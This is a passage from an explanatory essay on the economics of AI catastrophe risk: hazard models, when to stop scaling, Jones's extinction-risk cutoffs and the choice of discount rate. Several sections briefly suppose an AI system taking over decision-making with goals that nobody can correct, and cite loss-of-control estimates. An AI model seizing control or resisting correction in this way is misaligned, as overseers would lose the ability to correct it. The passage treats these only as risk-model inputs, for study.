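| Two a year | 8.5% |

The safest speed is one increment every two years. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the lowest-risk growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. They add, in a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can be finite when the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, but stays above zero as long as any state hazard exists.

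Still, the speed that is safest if people are bound to complete the scaling may be a poor guide to whether they should continue it. In the example, stopping altogether still leaves a hazard of 1 percent a year, so four years of it carry as much hazard as one increment at the best speed. Without state hazard, a complete stop would be the safest path, according to the 2024 version, even when fast progress is safer than slow progress.

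Safety policy can also change how speed affects the hazard. In the 2024 model, once the planner has begun to pay for protection, a brief acceleration lowers the total hazard as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). This threshold is 3 when β and γ are both 2, and 1 without a policy response. The result holds for protective measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately. AI safety involves both kinds of measure. One good method for detecting deception could serve every developer, but assessors have to test each new model individually.

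### Where the argument for speed can fail

The state-hazard argument requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology grows. The hazard is A · x, where A is technology and x now stands for the safety measures, with x = 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard at time t is (1 + t)^(k−2). With k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and humanity has a 13.5 percent chance of surviving. With k = 1.5, the hazard falls too slowly, so the total is infinite and survival is impossible. If technology stopped at its starting level, the total would be 1 and the chance of survival 37 percent, so stagnation would be the safest of the three paths.

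AI scaling looks closer to this example than to a balanced acceleration. More computing power directly speeds up AI capability, but it speeds up legislation, court cases and the training of inspectors much less. AI could also accelerate safety research, and then part of x would move with A. The size of that part matters more here than the speed of technology in general.

Their argument also assumes that the future becomes safe, but the wealth effect that is supposed to make it safe works slowly. In the illustration, the hazard takes decades to start falling, and it eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year. An 18-month takeoff leaves little time for richer voters to demand protection and for governments to provide it.

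The result also depends on a planner who responds correctly to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn it, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual spending on existential safety is far below the optimum. Growiec and Prettner add that if an AI system took over decisions before anyone recognised that growth was raising the hazard, and nobody could change its goals, it might never fund the protection that makes the hazard fall. The argument does not count against regulating how people use dangerous technology, because it relies on strict regulation to make the rich future safe.

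### Published probabilities and what they measure

Gan takes the 75 percent figure from the AI Futures Project and compares it with a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety and a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Growiec and Prettner report figures from the public forecasting platform Metaculus, the philosopher Toby Ord, and a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

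| Source and date | What the figure covers | Probability | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Loss of control in an 18-month takeoff at full speed | 75% | 1.39 |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 0.29 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5–10% (medians) | 0.05–0.11 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | 10% | 0.11 |
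| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.004 |

Individuals disagree even more. Growiec and Prettner list estimates ranging from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25 percent.

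The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes and conditions. Extinction is a narrower outcome than loss of control, and a forecast for 2100 includes futures in which nobody builds the dangerous system, perhaps because governments intervened. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent estimate applies only if development goes ahead at full speed. The project's estimate drops to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Several of the estimates also predate the most capable current systems. The low Metaculus figure may reflect a scoring bias, because nobody would be alive to penalize forecasters who wrongly predicted survival.

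A decision-maker needs the probability of catastrophe if development continues, and published totals can hide it. Growiec and Prettner break the total into four probabilities: that transformative AI (able to do all economically valuable work better than humans) arrives, p₁; that it takes over decision-making, p₂; that its goals conflict with human welfare, p₃; and that, if its goals are good at first, nobody can correct them later, p₄. The probability of catastrophe is

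p₁ · p₂ · p₃ + p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) · p₄

Setting all four probabilities to 0.5 gives a total risk of about 19 percent. A very different view, in which transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30 percent chance of taking over, gives nearly the same total with p₃ at 0.3 and p₄ at 0.5. Dividing each total by p₁ gives the risk if people build it, which is 37.5 percent in the first case and 19.5 percent in the second. Two people who quote almost the same total can therefore differ by almost a factor of two on the risk of building it. The authors chose the four values as illustrations because they know of no survey that has asked experts for them.

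### From a probability to a hazard per increment

To use one of these figures in a stopping rule, the decision-maker has to convert it into a hazard for each increment of scaling. A 10 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.9), or 0.105. If that hazard is spread evenly over ten doublings of the computing power used in training, it is about 1.05 percent per doubling.

Dividing the probability of catastrophe by the number of doublings gives a good estimate of the hazard per doubling only when the risk is small. A 75 percent probability spread over ten doublings implies a hazard of 0.139 per doubling, not 0.075. The number of doublings matters at least as much as the method of calculation. Computing power doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so an 18-month takeoff contains three doublings. The hazard is then 0.46 per doubling, which implies a 37 percent chance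 of catastrophe during each one.

Estimates of risk by 2100 are harder to convert into a hazard per doubling of computing power. At one doubling every six months, there would be nearly 150 doublings by 2100, far more than anyone expects chips and power stations to support. Forecasters must have fewer doublings in mind, and the hazard per doubling depends on how many. Better algorithms can also raise capability without extra computing power, so hazard per doubling only roughly approximates hazard per unit of capability.

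These conversions treat the whole figure as step hazard. If the 10 percent is all state hazard, taking twice as long over the same ten doublings raises it to 19 percent. In that case, an estimate of hazard per doubling is meaningful only with an assumed speed of scaling.

### How the shape of the hazard changes the answer

Spreading the hazard evenly over the doublings is a strong assumption. In Gan's scenario, the hazard per unit of capability grows exponentially, so three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability range. If a 10 percent total over ten doublings follows that pattern, the hazard is 0.32 percent for the first doubling, 0.97 percent for the sixth, 1.21 percent for the seventh and 2.34 percent for the last.

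Suppose the total probability of catastrophe over ten doublings is 10 percent, whether the hazard is spread evenly or rises as scaling continues. If the benefits of each doubling justify a hazard of up to 1.1 percent, all ten doublings pass the test under the even spread, but the developer should stop after the sixth under the rising hazard. If the benefits justify only 1 percent, the even spread rules out even the first doubling, while the rising hazard still allows six. In this example, a small change in how the benefits are valued affects the stopping point only when the hazard is spread evenly.

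Growiec and Prettner compare formulas for a different danger, the side effects of rapid growth after AI has taken over the economy. The hazard depends on consumption, C, measured as a multiple of subsistence. It may rise as a power of consumption, rise with its logarithm, or approach an upper limit. They use the last two in their numerical work because these give more conservative estimates of the danger. For the table, each formula's parameters make the hazard 0.1 percent a year when consumption is twice subsistence.

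| Consumption | Power, 0.05% × C | Logarithm | Upper limit of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.175% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 256 | 12.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The three curves are almost the same up to a consumption of 4, but by 256 the highest is 64 times the lowest. Even with careful observation, people could not distinguish the curves from experience at low consumption, so a safe record so far is little evidence of which curve is right. The choice of variable also matters, because if the hazard depends on consumption and not on capability, a developer who stops training stronger models but lets the AI economy keep growing has not capped it.

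A hazard that rises and then falls causes a different error, which is stopping too early. Suppose five increments remain, with hazards of 0.5, 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 percent, and the benefits of each justify accepting a hazard of 1 percent. A developer who judges only the next increment stops before the second. But the last four have a combined hazard of 3.5 percent and benefits that justify 4 percent, so continuing would be worthwhile if the later increments are that safe. Looking one increment ahead works when the hazard keeps rising relative to the benefits. Anyone who argues for scaling through a dangerous period has to show that the hazard falls afterward, and evidence for that would have to come from capability levels that nobody has reached.

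## Deriving the stopping point

A planner with estimates of the hazard can find the stopping point by comparing the value of keeping the current system with the value of taking one more small step. This comparison gives a general rule, and Jones's model of AI risk is a special case of it.

### The general rule

Let u(F) be the welfare that people enjoy each year at capability F, as long as no catastrophe has happened. Welfare after a catastrophe is zero. As in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability and h(F) is the state hazard, here counted per year. If the planner stops at F for good, welfare stays at u(F), but its weight shrinks each year at the discount rate plus the state hazard. Adding up all later years gives the value of stopping:

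V(F) = u(F) / (ρ + h(F))

If welfare is 100 a year, the discount rate is 2 percent and the state hazard is 0.5 percent, stopping is worth 100/(0.02 + 0.005), or 4,000.

Suppose the planner takes a small step of size ΔF and then stops. The step causes a catastrophe with probability k(F) · ΔF. Otherwise, the planner gets the value of stopping at the higher level. The step is worth taking if

(1 − k(F) · ΔF) · V(F + ΔF) > V(F)

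For a very small step, this means that the proportional growth of V has to exceed k. Since V is a fraction, its proportional growth is that of the numerator minus that of the denominator, or u′/u − h′/(ρ + h). The planner should therefore continue until

u′/u = k + h′/(ρ + h)

The left side is the proportional gain in welfare from the next unit of capability. On the right, k is the chance that the step itself causes a catastrophe. The last term covers the lasting rise in state hazard. Dividing by ρ + h capitalises this rise, converting a yearly hazard that continues indefinitely into an equally bad one-time probability.

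Suppose the next increment would raise welfare by 1 percent and has a step hazard of 0.3 percent. If it also permanently raises the state hazard from 0.5 to 0.51 percent a year, the capitalised rise is 0.0001/0.025, or 0.4 percent. Together these come to 0.7 percent, less than the welfare gain, so the planner should go ahead. If the state hazard rises to 0.52 percent instead, the total is 1.1 percent and the planner should stop. Such a small difference in the annual hazard can change the decision because it is permanent.

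The step's duration does not appear in the rule. People still enjoy u(F) while developers work on the next system, and this exactly offsets the discounting and the state hazard of the waiting period. Speed still affects how much hazard builds up along a long path, and it affects k if hurried steps are more dangerous.

### Two assumptions behind the rule

The first assumption is that nothing of value remains after the catastrophe. If people survived under the control of AI systems and their future was worth a fifth of V(F), the planner would lose only four fifths of V(F). The stopping rule would then multiply both k and the state hazard by four fifths.

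The other assumption, called single crossing, is that the gain from another step starts above its cost and falls below it only once. The planner can then decide whether to continue by looking only one step ahead. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which derives the step-hazard version of the rule for a firm's profits, gives a sufficient condition for single crossing. The percentage gain from each unit of capability must never rise and the hazard must never fall, with the percentage gain always falling, the hazard always rising, or both.

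The burglar's problem has the same structure. *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1*, part of Thomas Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, sets it out. A burglar adds to his fortune with each job but loses everything if he is caught. Suppose the average haul is $1,000 and the police catch him on one job in ten. With a fortune of X, another job is worth doing if 0.9 · (X + 1,000) is more than X, so he should retire once he has $9,000. His fortune never shrinks unless he is caught, so once another job stops being worthwhile, no later job will be either. Ferguson's chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls such problems monotone and shows that looking only one step ahead is optimal for them, with some extra conditions if there is no final date.

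### Jones's growth model

Jones considers an AI system that raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a hazard δ of human extinction in each year that people use it. The planner chooses T, the number of years of use. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year. The system is harmless once switched off. In the terms of the general rule, a year of use is one unit of capability, δ is the step hazard and the state hazard is zero.

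A year of use raises consumption by g, but it raises welfare by a smaller proportion, g/v(c). Here v(c), which equals u(c)/(u′(c) · c), expresses the worth of one more year alive in years of consumption. The rule then becomes g/v(c) = δ, or

v(c) = g/δ

The planner should use the system until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. Population and the discount rate scale the gain and the loss equally, so neither affects the stopping point.

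At Jones's value of v = 6 for the United States today, growth of 10 percent raises welfare by 10/6, or 1.67 percent, so the system is worth switching on only if the hazard is at most 1.67 percent a year.

Jones chose growth of 10 percent, five times the average US rate over the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He tries hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year, which he calls "completely made up".

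At a hazard of 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so the planner should continue until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility.

With logarithmic utility, v(c) = 6 + ln c, with today's consumption set to 1. For v(c) to reach 10, ln c has to rise to 4, so consumption has to grow to about 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The cumulative hazard is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, so the planner accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction.

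With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen only 57 percent. The planner stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2 percent chance.

At a hazard of 2 percent, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should stop at once for all three values of γ. When the yearly hazard doubles from 1 to 2 percent, a planner with logarithmic utility goes from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

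Applying Jones's formulas to other hazards shows that a safer system does not always lead to a lower total risk.

| Hazard per year of use | Log utility: years of use, total risk | γ = 2: years of use, total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 years, 0% | 0 years, 0% |
| 1.5% | 7 years, 10% | 0.9 years, 1.4% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% | 27 years, 2.6% |

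The planner responds to a safer system by using it for longer. With logarithmic utility, the extra years always add more risk than the lower hazard removes, so the total risk rises toward 63 percent as the yearly hazard approaches zero. At a hazard of 0.5 percent, this planner would accept about a 50 percent chance of human extinction to make people more than a million times as rich as today. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4 percent at any growth rate, because it depends only on g/δ.

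The model assumes that growth ends when people switch the AI off, which makes using it look more attractive than it is. Tom Houlden (2024) extends Jones's paper to allow for 2 percent growth without AI. In the case closest to the 40-year one above, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, because people who stop still get richer, but more slowly.

The acceptable hazard also depends on how rich people are. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year. For a person at twice the average, the limit is about 0.8 percent. Jones concludes that people in poor countries would be more willing to take such gambles. But his utility function is a poor guide to how much more willing they would be, because with γ = 2 it assigns negative utility to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700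 a year, which implies that they would be better off dead.

### Cutoffs for a one-time risk

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single gamble. Society either never adopts the AI system or adopts it permanently, in which case everyone dies immediately with some probability. The risk cutoff, p\*, is the largest probability at which adopting the system is still worthwhile:

p\* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if people survive)

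Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately. Welfare is the discounted sum of everyone's utility, including that of people born later. Pure time preference minus the birth rate is 1 percent, and adding the death rate gives an effective discount rate, r, of 2 percent.

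With γ = 2, a person's utility is 7 − 1/c, and total welfare per person alive today is

U = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

The first term is the welfare people would have if they were always at the ceiling of 7, and the second is what they lose by being below it. Without AI, welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. Growth of 10 percent reduces the shortfall from 25 to 8.3, so welfare rises to 341.7 and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption removes the shortfall, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent.

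Even unlimited wealth is therefore worth only a 7.1 percent risk. Most of the value of the future comes from being alive at today's standard of living, and ordinary growth would eventually bring most of the rest. SIEPR reports Jones as saying that 10 percent growth would be just as good as a singularity, since everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates.

The cutoffs change dramatically if AI also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

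| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate reduces r from 2 to 1.5 percent. In the formula for γ = 2, this raises the first term from 7/0.02 = 350 to 7/0.015 = 467. No amount of extra consumption could have the same effect, because consumption can only reduce the shortfall of 25. Even without extra growth, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26 percent.

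Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as being "in the same units". Extra consumption adds less and less utility as people get richer, while an extra year of life adds a full year's utility however rich they are. In his slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones says that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television, but they do need more years to enjoy what they have. In this model, only the total risk of death matters, whether the cause is cancer or AI.

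In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches higher figures by counting only life expectancy. He compares building AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years, so their life expectancy would increase as long as the risk of immediate death was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, not those of the future generations that extinction would prevent.

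At γ = 2, the AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for extinction or a similar outcome are above the 4.9 percent cutoff for growth alone but far below the 29 percent cutoff with halved mortality. For anyone who accepts those estimates, the decision therefore depends on how much AI would reduce mortality through medicine. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent for development at full speed is above every cutoff in the table where γ is 2 or 3.

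These high cutoffs assume that the whole improvement in health depends on AI. If medical research without the dangerous system would also halve deaths, but 20 years later, welfare without AI rises from 325 to about 402, and the cutoff at γ = 2 and 10 percent growth falls from 29 to about 12 percent. It would fall further if existing AI systems brought the cures sooner. A planner should therefore count only the years of life that the next increment adds to what current systems can deliver.

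Another objection concerns population. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster, and his planner counts every additional person in full. The blog post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* considers a case where AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The planner accepts a 52 percent risk of extinction if people are counted in full, 36 percent if the value of population rises only with its logarithm, and 8 percent with a still more curved function.

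That 8 percent is close to the 7.1 percent Jones finds for infinite consumption alone, because at today's population the more curved function gives additional people almost no value. But the function also gives almost no value to longer lives for existing people, because the model counts longer lives only as a larger population. Bostrom's figure of 33 percent for 20 extra years of life shows that longer lives can justify a large risk even if additional people count for nothing.

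The blog post also warns against using such a cutoff repeatedly. Jones's 4.9 percent is the most risk society should accept for a permanent move to 10 percent growth, which it can make only once. A developer who accepted a 4.9 percent risk for each of ten model generations would run a total risk of about 40 percent. For a sequence of generations, the planner needs the general rule of comparing each generation's risk with the benefit that generation adds.

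### How much a year of life is worth

Growiec and Prettner ask nearly the same question as Jones but get a very different answer when γ = 2. They assume that AI either kills everyone immediately or raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and they discount at 3 percent. With logarithmic utility, their planner accepts a risk of up to 45 percent, which is similar to Jones's results. With γ = 2, their planner accepts only about 0.001 percent, or one chance in 87,000, while Jones's utility function would give 7.8 percent for the same scenario.

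The gap arises because the papers set different consumption levels at which life becomes worth living. Jones chooses the level that makes a year of life worth 6 years of consumption today. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, the minimum that keeps a person alive, and measure consumption in multiples of it. Their cutoffs fit their formulas only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. Using Jones's figure of $40,000 for average US consumption, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year.

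With γ = 2, people that far above subsistence are within a few thousandths of a percent of the ceiling of utility, so more wealth can hardly improve their lives. A year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption. No one behaves as if that were true, since people routinely accept small risks of death for higher pay. With logarithmic utility, the same assumption puts a year of life at about 11 years of consumption, so the two papers roughly agree in that case.

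Jones's calibration is therefore the better guide at γ = 2, and a planner should not treat one chance in 87,000 as the cautious end of a range of equally good estimates. One weakness of his calibration is that the figure of 6 comes from the small risks that people accept at work or on the road, while Jones applies it to a large risk that everyone faces at once. Growiec and Prettner caution that nobody knows whether one parameter can describe both how people spread consumption over time and how humanity should treat existential risk.

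### When a dangerous stretch is worth crossing

Looking one step ahead fails if the hazard rises and then falls. The example below has three capability levels and a discount rate of 2 percent. The state hazard is highest at the middle level, where AI helps attackers more than defenders, and lowest at the top level, where AI has made defence much stronger.

| Level | Welfare per year | State hazard per year | Value of stopping there | Step hazard to reach it |
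|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 0.5% | 4,000 | none |
| Middle | 104 | 1% | 3,467 | 1% |
| Top | 110 | 0.2% | 5,000 | 2% |

Crossing quickly to the top level is worth 0.99 × 0.98 × 5,000, or 4,851, which is 21 percent more than the 4,000 from stopping at the current level, so the planner should cross. A planner who looks only at the next step would stop, because that step is worth 0.99 × 3,467, or 3,432.

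That conclusion depends on reaching the top level and finding it as safe as expected. Suppose the planner will learn only at the middle level whether this is possible, and must stay there if it is not. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 40 percent. At a 30 percent chance, crossing is worth 3,858, less than the 4,000 from stopping now.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe, such as Jones's growth model. If existing technology is dangerous and the next increment makes it safer, h′ is negative and the last term of the general rule counts in favour of continuing. A planner who includes this effect can still go wrong by checking only the next step, because here the improvement comes one level later.

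Low curvature can cause the same error even when the hazard is constant. If γ is below 1, the value of a year of life falls as people get richer, so each year of AI growth adds a larger percentage to welfare than the last. With γ = 0.5 and a hazard of 2 percent, the first year of use in Jones's model raises welfare by only 1.67 percent, so a planner looking one step ahead would never start. With continued use, the annual gain approaches 5 percent and expected welfare grows without limit. Under the formula, the best choice is then to use the system forever, even though extinction is eventually certain. This is a good reason to distrust utility functions with γ below 1.

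Modellers make this mistake in practice. In August 2025, Houlden corrected his extension of Jones's paper because the code behind one table found local optima instead of global ones, and so missed cases in which pausing AI was best. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which derives a similar marginal condition for when to deploy a superintelligent system, warns in a footnote that the condition holds only locally. Modellers can avoid the mistake by calculating the expected value of stopping at every level within reach, and using the marginal rule only if those values rise to a single peak and then fall.

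### Is extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths?

Jones's planner counts a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, and Jones admits that many people would reject this equivalence. The objection matters most for the cutoffs that assume halved mortality, because they come from weighing deaths from cancer and heart disease directly against a chance that everyone dies.

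In Jones's second model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is as bad as separate deaths that kill a tenth of humanity, because births are a fixed proportion of the people alive. If a tenth of humanity dies, every later generation is a tenth smaller, so the total loss equals the expected loss from the extinction risk. But real populations can recover, as Europe's did after the Black Death. If they do, the extinction risk is worse than the separate deaths, even for a planner with no special aversion to extinction, because extinction prevents recovery.

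Growiec and Prettner also argue that humanity can insure itself against individual deaths by having children, but not against extinction. They cite the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that evolution favours more aversion to risks that strike everyone together than to equal risks that strike people separately. Growiec and Prettner account for this by raising the discount rate. That would make no difference in Jones's growth model, where the discount rate cancels, so it is clearer to give extinction a larger weight directly.

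Suppose extinction is twice as bad as the welfare loss in Jones's calculation. The step hazard then counts double in the general rule, and the highest hazard that justifies 10 percent growth falls from 1.67 to 0.83 percent a year. The planner with logarithmic utility, who accepted 40 years of use at a hazard of 1 percent, would now stop at once. With γ = 2, the one-time cutoff for 10 percent growth falls from 4.9 to 2.5 percent, and the cutoff with halved mortality falls from 29 to 17 percent.

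The argument from recovery does not apply if, as in Bostrom's calculation, only people alive today count, because a tenth of them die on average in either case. A planner who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent has reason to give extinction extra weight. How much depends partly on how heavily the planner discounts those generations' welfare.

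## Choosing the discount rate and whose welfare counts

A planner who counts later generations still has to decide how much weight to give their welfare relative to that of people alive now. That weight depends on the rate of pure time preference, ρ, and economists have argued about the right rate for most of a century. The choice of ρ determines some decisions about AI and has no effect on others.

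### When the discount rate changes the answer

The discount rate does not affect the decision if all the danger comes from taking the step and the gains last as long as the world does. Suppose an increment permanently raises yearly welfare from 100 to 105, with a step hazard of 1 percent and no state hazard. At a discount rate of ρ, stopping is worth 100/ρ and going ahead is worth 0.99 × 105/ρ, or about 104/ρ. Going ahead is about 4 percent better at any discount rate, because a catastrophe would remove exactly the years that the increment would have improved.

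Now suppose the same increment also permanently raises the state hazard from 0.1 to 0.15 percent a year. Under the general stopping rule, the planner compares the 5 percent welfare gain with the sum of the step hazard and the capitalised rise in state hazard, 0.0005/(ρ + 0.001).

| ρ | Cost of the lasting hazard | Total cost, with the step hazard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.6% | 2.6% | Go ahead |
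| 1% | 4.5% | 5.5% | Stop |
| 0.1% | 25% | 26% | Stop |

The rule is exact only for very small steps, but comparing the full values of stopping and going ahead gives the same decisions. Going ahead raises expected welfare by 2.3 percent when ρ is 3 percent, but lowers it by 0.6 percent when ρ is 1 percent and by 17 percent when ρ is 0.1 percent. The decision changes from going ahead to stopping when ρ falls below about 1.2 percent.

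The discount rate matters because the harm from the extra hazard builds up slowly. The hazard lowers the chance of surviving the next 50 years by only 2.5 percent, but the next 500 years by 22 percent. At a ρ of 3 percent, welfare 500 years from now has almost no weight, so the calculation ignores most of the loss.

Discounting also matters if the gains are temporary. Suppose the increment leaves no lasting hazard, but people would have got the same benefits 20 years later without it. The 5 percent gain then lasts only 20 years. It is worth 2.3 percent of all future welfare if ρ is 3 percent, 0.9 percent if ρ is 1 percent, and 0.1 percent if ρ is 0.1 percent. With a step hazard of 1 percent, only the planner who discounts at 3 percent should go ahead.

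A lower ρ favors stopping in both examples because the losses come later than the gains. It would favor going ahead if the gains came later.

### The Ramsey rule and the dispute over climate change

Many of the discount rates that economists quote apply to money and not to welfare. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1928 how the two are related:

r = ρ + γ · g

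Here r is the discount rate for consumption, and g is its growth rate. Because an extra dollar adds less utility when people are richer, a growing society should discount later dollars even if ρ is zero. Ramsey thought ρ should be zero and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

The best-known dispute about these numbers followed the Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government. Stern set ρ at 0.1 percent and γ at 1, and expected growth of about 1.3 percent a year, so his r was 1.4 percent. Nordhaus, the creator of DICE, used a ρ of 1.5 percent and a γ of 2, so his r was about 5.5 percent at 2 percent growth. Damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth about $250 today at Stern's rate and about $4 at Nordhaus's. Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favored a modest start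 and gradual tightening.

Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match the returns people actually earn on investments. He also considered a flaw in the climate that does nothing for two centuries and then costs 0.1 percent of consumption every year forever. On Stern's assumptions, which include a ρ near zero, people today should be willing to pay up to 56 percent of a year's world consumption to remove it. Stern argued on ethical grounds that market returns, which show how living people treat their own savings, cannot settle how much later generations should count.

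For AI stopping rules, the relevant discount rate is ρ alone, because u already measures welfare. Discounting lives at the consumption rate, r = ρ + γ · g, is a serious mistake when AI speeds up growth. With γ = 2, ρ at 1 percent and growth of 10 percent, r is 21 percent, and a planner using it would count a life 20 years from now as only 1.5 percent of a life today. But people put a higher dollar value on their lives as they get richer. In this example, the dollar value of a year of life grows by about 20 percent a year, which cancels the γ · g term and leaves a rate of about 1 percent.

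Nordhaus's appeal to markets is weaker for extinction than for climate damage, since nobody trades in the survival of people 500 years from now, but his warning about extreme implications still applies. At a ρ of 0.1 percent and a state hazard of 0.1 percent, an increment that adds one chance in 10,000 a year to the hazard has a capitalised cost of 5 percent. A planner with a very low ρ would therefore be basing decisions on differences in an AI system's hazard that are too small for anyone to measure.

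### Keeping the hazard separate from the discount rate

Stern's 0.1 percent was his allowance for the chance of human extinction, not a measure of impatience. It implies an extinction risk of about 10 percent per century. The idea of treating a risk of death as a discount rate goes back to the economist Menahem Yaari, who showed in 1965 that a consumer with an uncertain lifespan should discount later consumption more heavily. With a constant hazard h, the effective rate is ρ + h, as in the pollution models.

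This shortcut works only if the decision leaves h unchanged. In the example with a lasting hazard, a planner with a ρ of 1 percent might add today's hazard of 0.1 percent and use a fixed rate of 1.1 percent. Stopping would then be worth 100/0.011, or 9,091, and going ahead would seem to be worth 0.99 × 105/0.011, or 9,450. But going ahead raises the hazard, so the correct rate after the step is 1.15 percent and the true value of going ahead is only 9,039. The fixed rate leaves out the added hazard, which makes a small loss look like a gain of 4 percent. At a ρ of 0.1 percent, the same mistake would make a loss of 17 percent look like the same gain.

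A planner can also count the hazard twice by using Stern's 0.1 percent as ρ and then adding a state hazard for the same extinction risk. Stern's own view corresponds to a ρ of zero and a hazard of 0.1 percent. With those values, the step in the example lowers expected welfare by 31 percent rather than 17 percent.

Jones's second model avoids the mistake of using a fixed discount rate. It has two effective rates, one for the world with AI and one for the world without it. The rates differ because AI changes the death rate, which is part of how heavily the planner discounts the future.

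### Why longer lives reverse the effect of low discounting

In Jones's main case, the effective discount rates are 2 percent without AI and 1.5 percent if AI halves deaths. To put more weight on the future, he lowers ρ minus the birth rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, so the two rates become 0.55 and 0.05 percent. The table gives the risk cutoffs for AI that immediately makes consumption infinite.

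| γ | Main case, deaths unchanged | Main case, deaths halved | Less discounting, deaths unchanged | Less discounting, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 27% | 0.9% | 91% |

When deaths are unchanged, a planner who discounts the future less is more cautious, and the cutoff falls toward zero as the effective discount rate does. This is because the gain from AI is temporary. With γ = 2, ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the utility ceiling anyway. If there were no growth without AI, the gain would be permanent, and Jones's formula would give a cutoff of 14 percent at every discount rate.

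When AI halves deaths, the result reverses. At γ = 2, welfare without AI is 7/0.0055 − 1/0.0255, or about 1,233, and welfare with AI is 7/0.0005, or 14,000. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 1,233/14,000, or 91 percent. If the planner discounted less, welfare with AI would grow without limit as the effective discount rate with AI approached zero, while welfare without AI would stay finite.

This gain comes mostly from people not yet born, because with Jones's constant birth rate the population grows half a percentage point a year faster forever. After a thousand years it would be about 150 times as large as without AI, and 61 percent of the welfare in the successful case comes after those thousand years.

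Jones recognises the concern and offers another example to show that it is not important. In this example, a fixed number of people are born each year, everyone lives equally long, and the planner does not discount. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. That is still a very large risk, but this example also lets the population grow. If births fell by half when lifespans doubled, the population would stay the same, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept no risk for the longer lives.

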